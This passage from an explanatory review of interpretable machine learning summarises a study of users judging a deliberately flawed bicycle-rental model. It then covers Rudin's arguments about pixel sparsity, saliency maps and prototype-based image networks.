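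In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people an additive model of hourly bicycle rentals. The model was deliberately trained on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, such as one showing higher demand in strong wind. The participants saw every curve and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They identified the model's faulty regions 33 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. A conversational assistant helped no more than written guidance. But everyone saw the curves and knew that the model was flawed, so the improvement may have come from common sense or practice.

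### Pixels and other raw inputs

All these studies used inputs with an everyday meaning, such as the number of bathrooms or wind speed. Pixels have no such meaning, since the same pixel can show a bird's beak in one photograph and the sky in the next, so Rudin concludes that sparsity in pixels makes no sense. The maps of selected pixels for handwritten digits were informative only because the digits always fill the same part of the image.

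Even a map for a single image shows only which parts of the image a network uses. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Learned directions can describe shapes instead of single pixels, but each may combine hundreds of pixels.

Rudin's preferred solution is a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. The network calculates its prediction from the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones Rudin's colleagues derived them from. However, they learn their own measure of similarity, so a reader can see that the network matched two throats but not whether colour, texture or outline made them similar.
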